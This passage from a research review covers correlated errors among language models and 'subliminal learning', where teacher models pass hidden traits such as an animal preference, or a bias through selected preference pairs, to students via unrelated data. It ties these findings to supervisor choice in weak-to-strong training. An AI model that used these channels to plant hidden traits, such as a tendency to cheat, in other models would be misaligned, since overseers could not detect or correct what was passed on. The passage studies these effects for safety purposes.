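On the Open LLM Leaderboard, sharing a company and an architecture adds more agreement than this difference in accuracy. On HELM, the accuracy difference adds about six times as much agreement as sharing a company. Family clearly matters in both datasets, but two accurate models from different companies can easily be more alike than two less accurate models from the same company.

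Some pairs of models from different companies make surprisingly similar errors. On HELM, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 were both wrong on about 3,100 questions, and they chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of them, all but about four. The rate was 97% for two Llama models, one of which was built on the other. Agreement as high as that between the Google and Writer models would be very unlikely if the companies had developed them independently, but according to the paper, there is no known public statement linking the two.

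Models also give similar answers when there is no correct one. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave more than 70 models open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time. They plotted 50 metaphors from each of 25 models and found two main clusters, one describing time as a river and a smaller one describing it as a weaver. Across 100 requests, the average similarity between two models' answers, measured by comparing numerical representations of their meaning, ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3's answers had an average similarity of 0.82 to a Qwen model's and 0.81 to GPT-4o's.

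The similarity scores are hard to judge without knowing how closely people's answers to the same request would match each other. Random pairs of answers scored between 0.1 and 0.2, but the two answers in each pair came from different requests, so they would differ in topic anyway. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the similarity between models may come from shared data or from training on other models' output, but note that developers disclose too little to confirm either.

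### Hidden traits and shared starting weights

Subliminal learning gives more direct evidence that lineage can affect what a student learns. Cloud and colleagues (2025) reported that a model with a trait, such as a liking for owls, could pass it to a student through data unrelated to the trait. In the main experiment, the teacher wrote sequences of numbers, and a student trained on them came to prefer owls too. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that this worked when teacher and student came from the same base model, but not when, for example, GPT-4.1 taught a Qwen model.

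A toy example shows how this could happen. Suppose a model's number sequences depend on the sum of two weights, *a* + *b*, and its liking for owls depends on *a* alone. Training the teacher to like owls raises *a* by 1. This raises *a* + *b* by 1 and changes the numbers the teacher writes. A student with the same starting weights can match those numbers by raising *a* + *b* by 1. Gradient descent, the usual training method, changes both weights equally, so *a* rises by 0.5. The student gains half the teacher's extra liking for owls, although it trained only on numbers.

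In a model from another family, the liking for owls might depend on a third weight, *c*. Learning the same numbers would then leave that liking unchanged.

Cloud and colleagues' theory makes a more general version of this argument. Let Δ be a small change in the teacher's weights, and let *J* describe how small changes in the weights affect the outputs on the training prompts. If the student starts from the same weights and minimizes squared error, its first step is proportional to *J*ᵀ*J*Δ, and

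$$(J^\top J\Delta)\cdot\Delta = \|J\Delta\|^2 \ge 0.$$

The student's weights therefore can't move against the teacher's change, whatever the prompts are about. If the student starts from different weights, it has a different *J* and the guarantee no longer holds. The argument covers only one small step. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) presents evidence from a model of handwritten digits that the student can keep moving in the teacher's direction over many steps.

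Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) report in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that telling a language model it loves cats has much the same effect as adding a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to its activations. A student model trained on number sequences from this teacher learns a similar vector. When the researchers removed the vector from the teacher's activations while it wrote the numbers, the student picked up almost none of the trait.

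Adding a trait's vector usually helped a model predict number sequences that a copy of itself had written under the influence of the same trait. But OLMo's vectors made it worse at predicting Qwen's sequences. Two versions of OLMo-3 with different later training could each use their own vectors to predict the other's sequences, as one would expect if their shared origin matters.

Skills can pass between models in the same way. Dubiński and colleagues trained a Qwen model to count letters, had it answer unrelated instructions, and trained a fresh copy of Qwen on the answers. The copy's letter-counting accuracy rose from 27.3% to 44.1%, and to 59.8% when they trained only the attention layers of both models. An NVIDIA Nemotron student scored 9.5% after training on the Qwen teacher's answers and 9.3% after training on answers from an ordinary Qwen model. Nemotron could learn the task, since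 training on it directly raised its accuracy to 80.9%.

### Does sharing a family help a trait pass?

Later experiments found that traits can pass between different models, although usually much more weakly. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that teacher and student must have the same starting weights for traits to pass. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested this in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* by varying starting weights, training data, data order, model size and architecture. The teacher models had learned to prefer a particular animal and wrote number sequences for the students.

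The table shows how often a student's preference for the animal exceeded that of every control student, whose number sequences came from a model without the preference. The last column gives the median rise in the probability of naming the animal among the students that exceeded every control.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
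| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different sizes of Pythia | 18% | 1.9 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

In subliminal learning from numbers, transfer between two sizes of Pythia was about as weak as transfer between Pythia and OLMo. Whether the student is a copy of the teacher matters much more than whether the two share a family. In a weak-to-strong experiment, the supervisor and student usually differ in size, so they can't have the same starting weights even if they share a family. The Llama pair may be a partial exception, because pruning keeps part of the larger model, but the transfer experiments don't test pruned models.

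Shared training data can matter more than shared starting weights. In a separate set of OLMo models, 48% of students that shared only training data with the teacher exceeded every control, compared with 37% of those that shared only starting weights. The strongest results between different Pythia models tended to come from long training that made the students worse at predicting ordinary text, so these results may overstate what would happen in practice.

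The type of training signal also matters. When Tang and colleagues trained students on the teacher's next-token probabilities, the students picked up the teacher's animal preference in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, and same-model pairs had no consistent advantage in the main comparison. But these probabilities can reveal the preference directly, because the teacher could give the animal's name a higher probability as the next word even though the training text never mentioned it. In a test that used only the teacher's top tokens, leaving animal names out of the training signal eliminated almost all transfer from a small Pythia to a larger one.

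Hidden traits can also pass between different models through preference data. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) starts with existing pairs of replies and selects those where a biasing instruction most increases the teacher's preference for the chosen reply over the rejected one. Training on the selected pairs transfers the bias to different student models. A supervisor from another family may therefore offer less protection against hidden traits when it selects preference pairs than when it writes numbers.

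Subliminal learning is also sensitive to details of training. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that the effect depended on how many weights LoRA added and disappeared when they trained all of a model's weights. It also usually weakened or disappeared when they changed the system prompt between training and testing, and they didn't find it in Llama 3.1. Tang and colleagues did find the effect after training all the weights of a small Pythia model, so LoRA isn't necessary. But many weak-to-strong experiments use LoRA, and their results may not show how much hidden transfer would occur under full training.

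These findings concern traits outside the task, so they don't show whether a same-family supervisor raises or lowers PGR. Two supervisors could bring a student to the same accuracy on science questions while one also passed on a preference or a tendency to cheat. PGR wouldn't capture that difference. Researchers would need to test the student's other behavior and compare it with that of a student whose supervisor lacked the trait.

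### Finding accurate supervisors that make different mistakes

If models from different developers are becoming more alike, choosing a supervisor from another family will tend to add less variety. Goel and colleagues point out that this could reduce the gains from training models on each other's labels. However, their 130-model comparison covers models of similar accuracy, while a weak supervisor and a strong student may differ considerably in accuracy.

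As a rough estimate, the HELM regression in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* predicts that two models from different companies, both one standard deviation more accurate than average, will choose the same wrong answer 74% of the time when both are wrong. If one is instead a standard deviation less accurate than average, the prediction falls to 58%. This suggests that supervisors whose mistakes differ from the student's are still fairly easy to find among less accurate models, but their labels are also worse. A more accurate supervisor would probably share more of the student's mistakes, even if it came from another company.

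Developers may do better to look for a supervisor that was trained differently than for one from a different company. A supervisor pretrained on specialist data might be accurate on a task for reasons unrelated to what the student has learned. Starting from a base model could also avoid some of the similarity that instruction tuning seems to add. Neither choice guarantees a useful difference, so it makes sense to compare candidates' answers on a labelled sample of the task before training the student. Even models from different companies can make nearly identical errors, as Google's and Writer's did.
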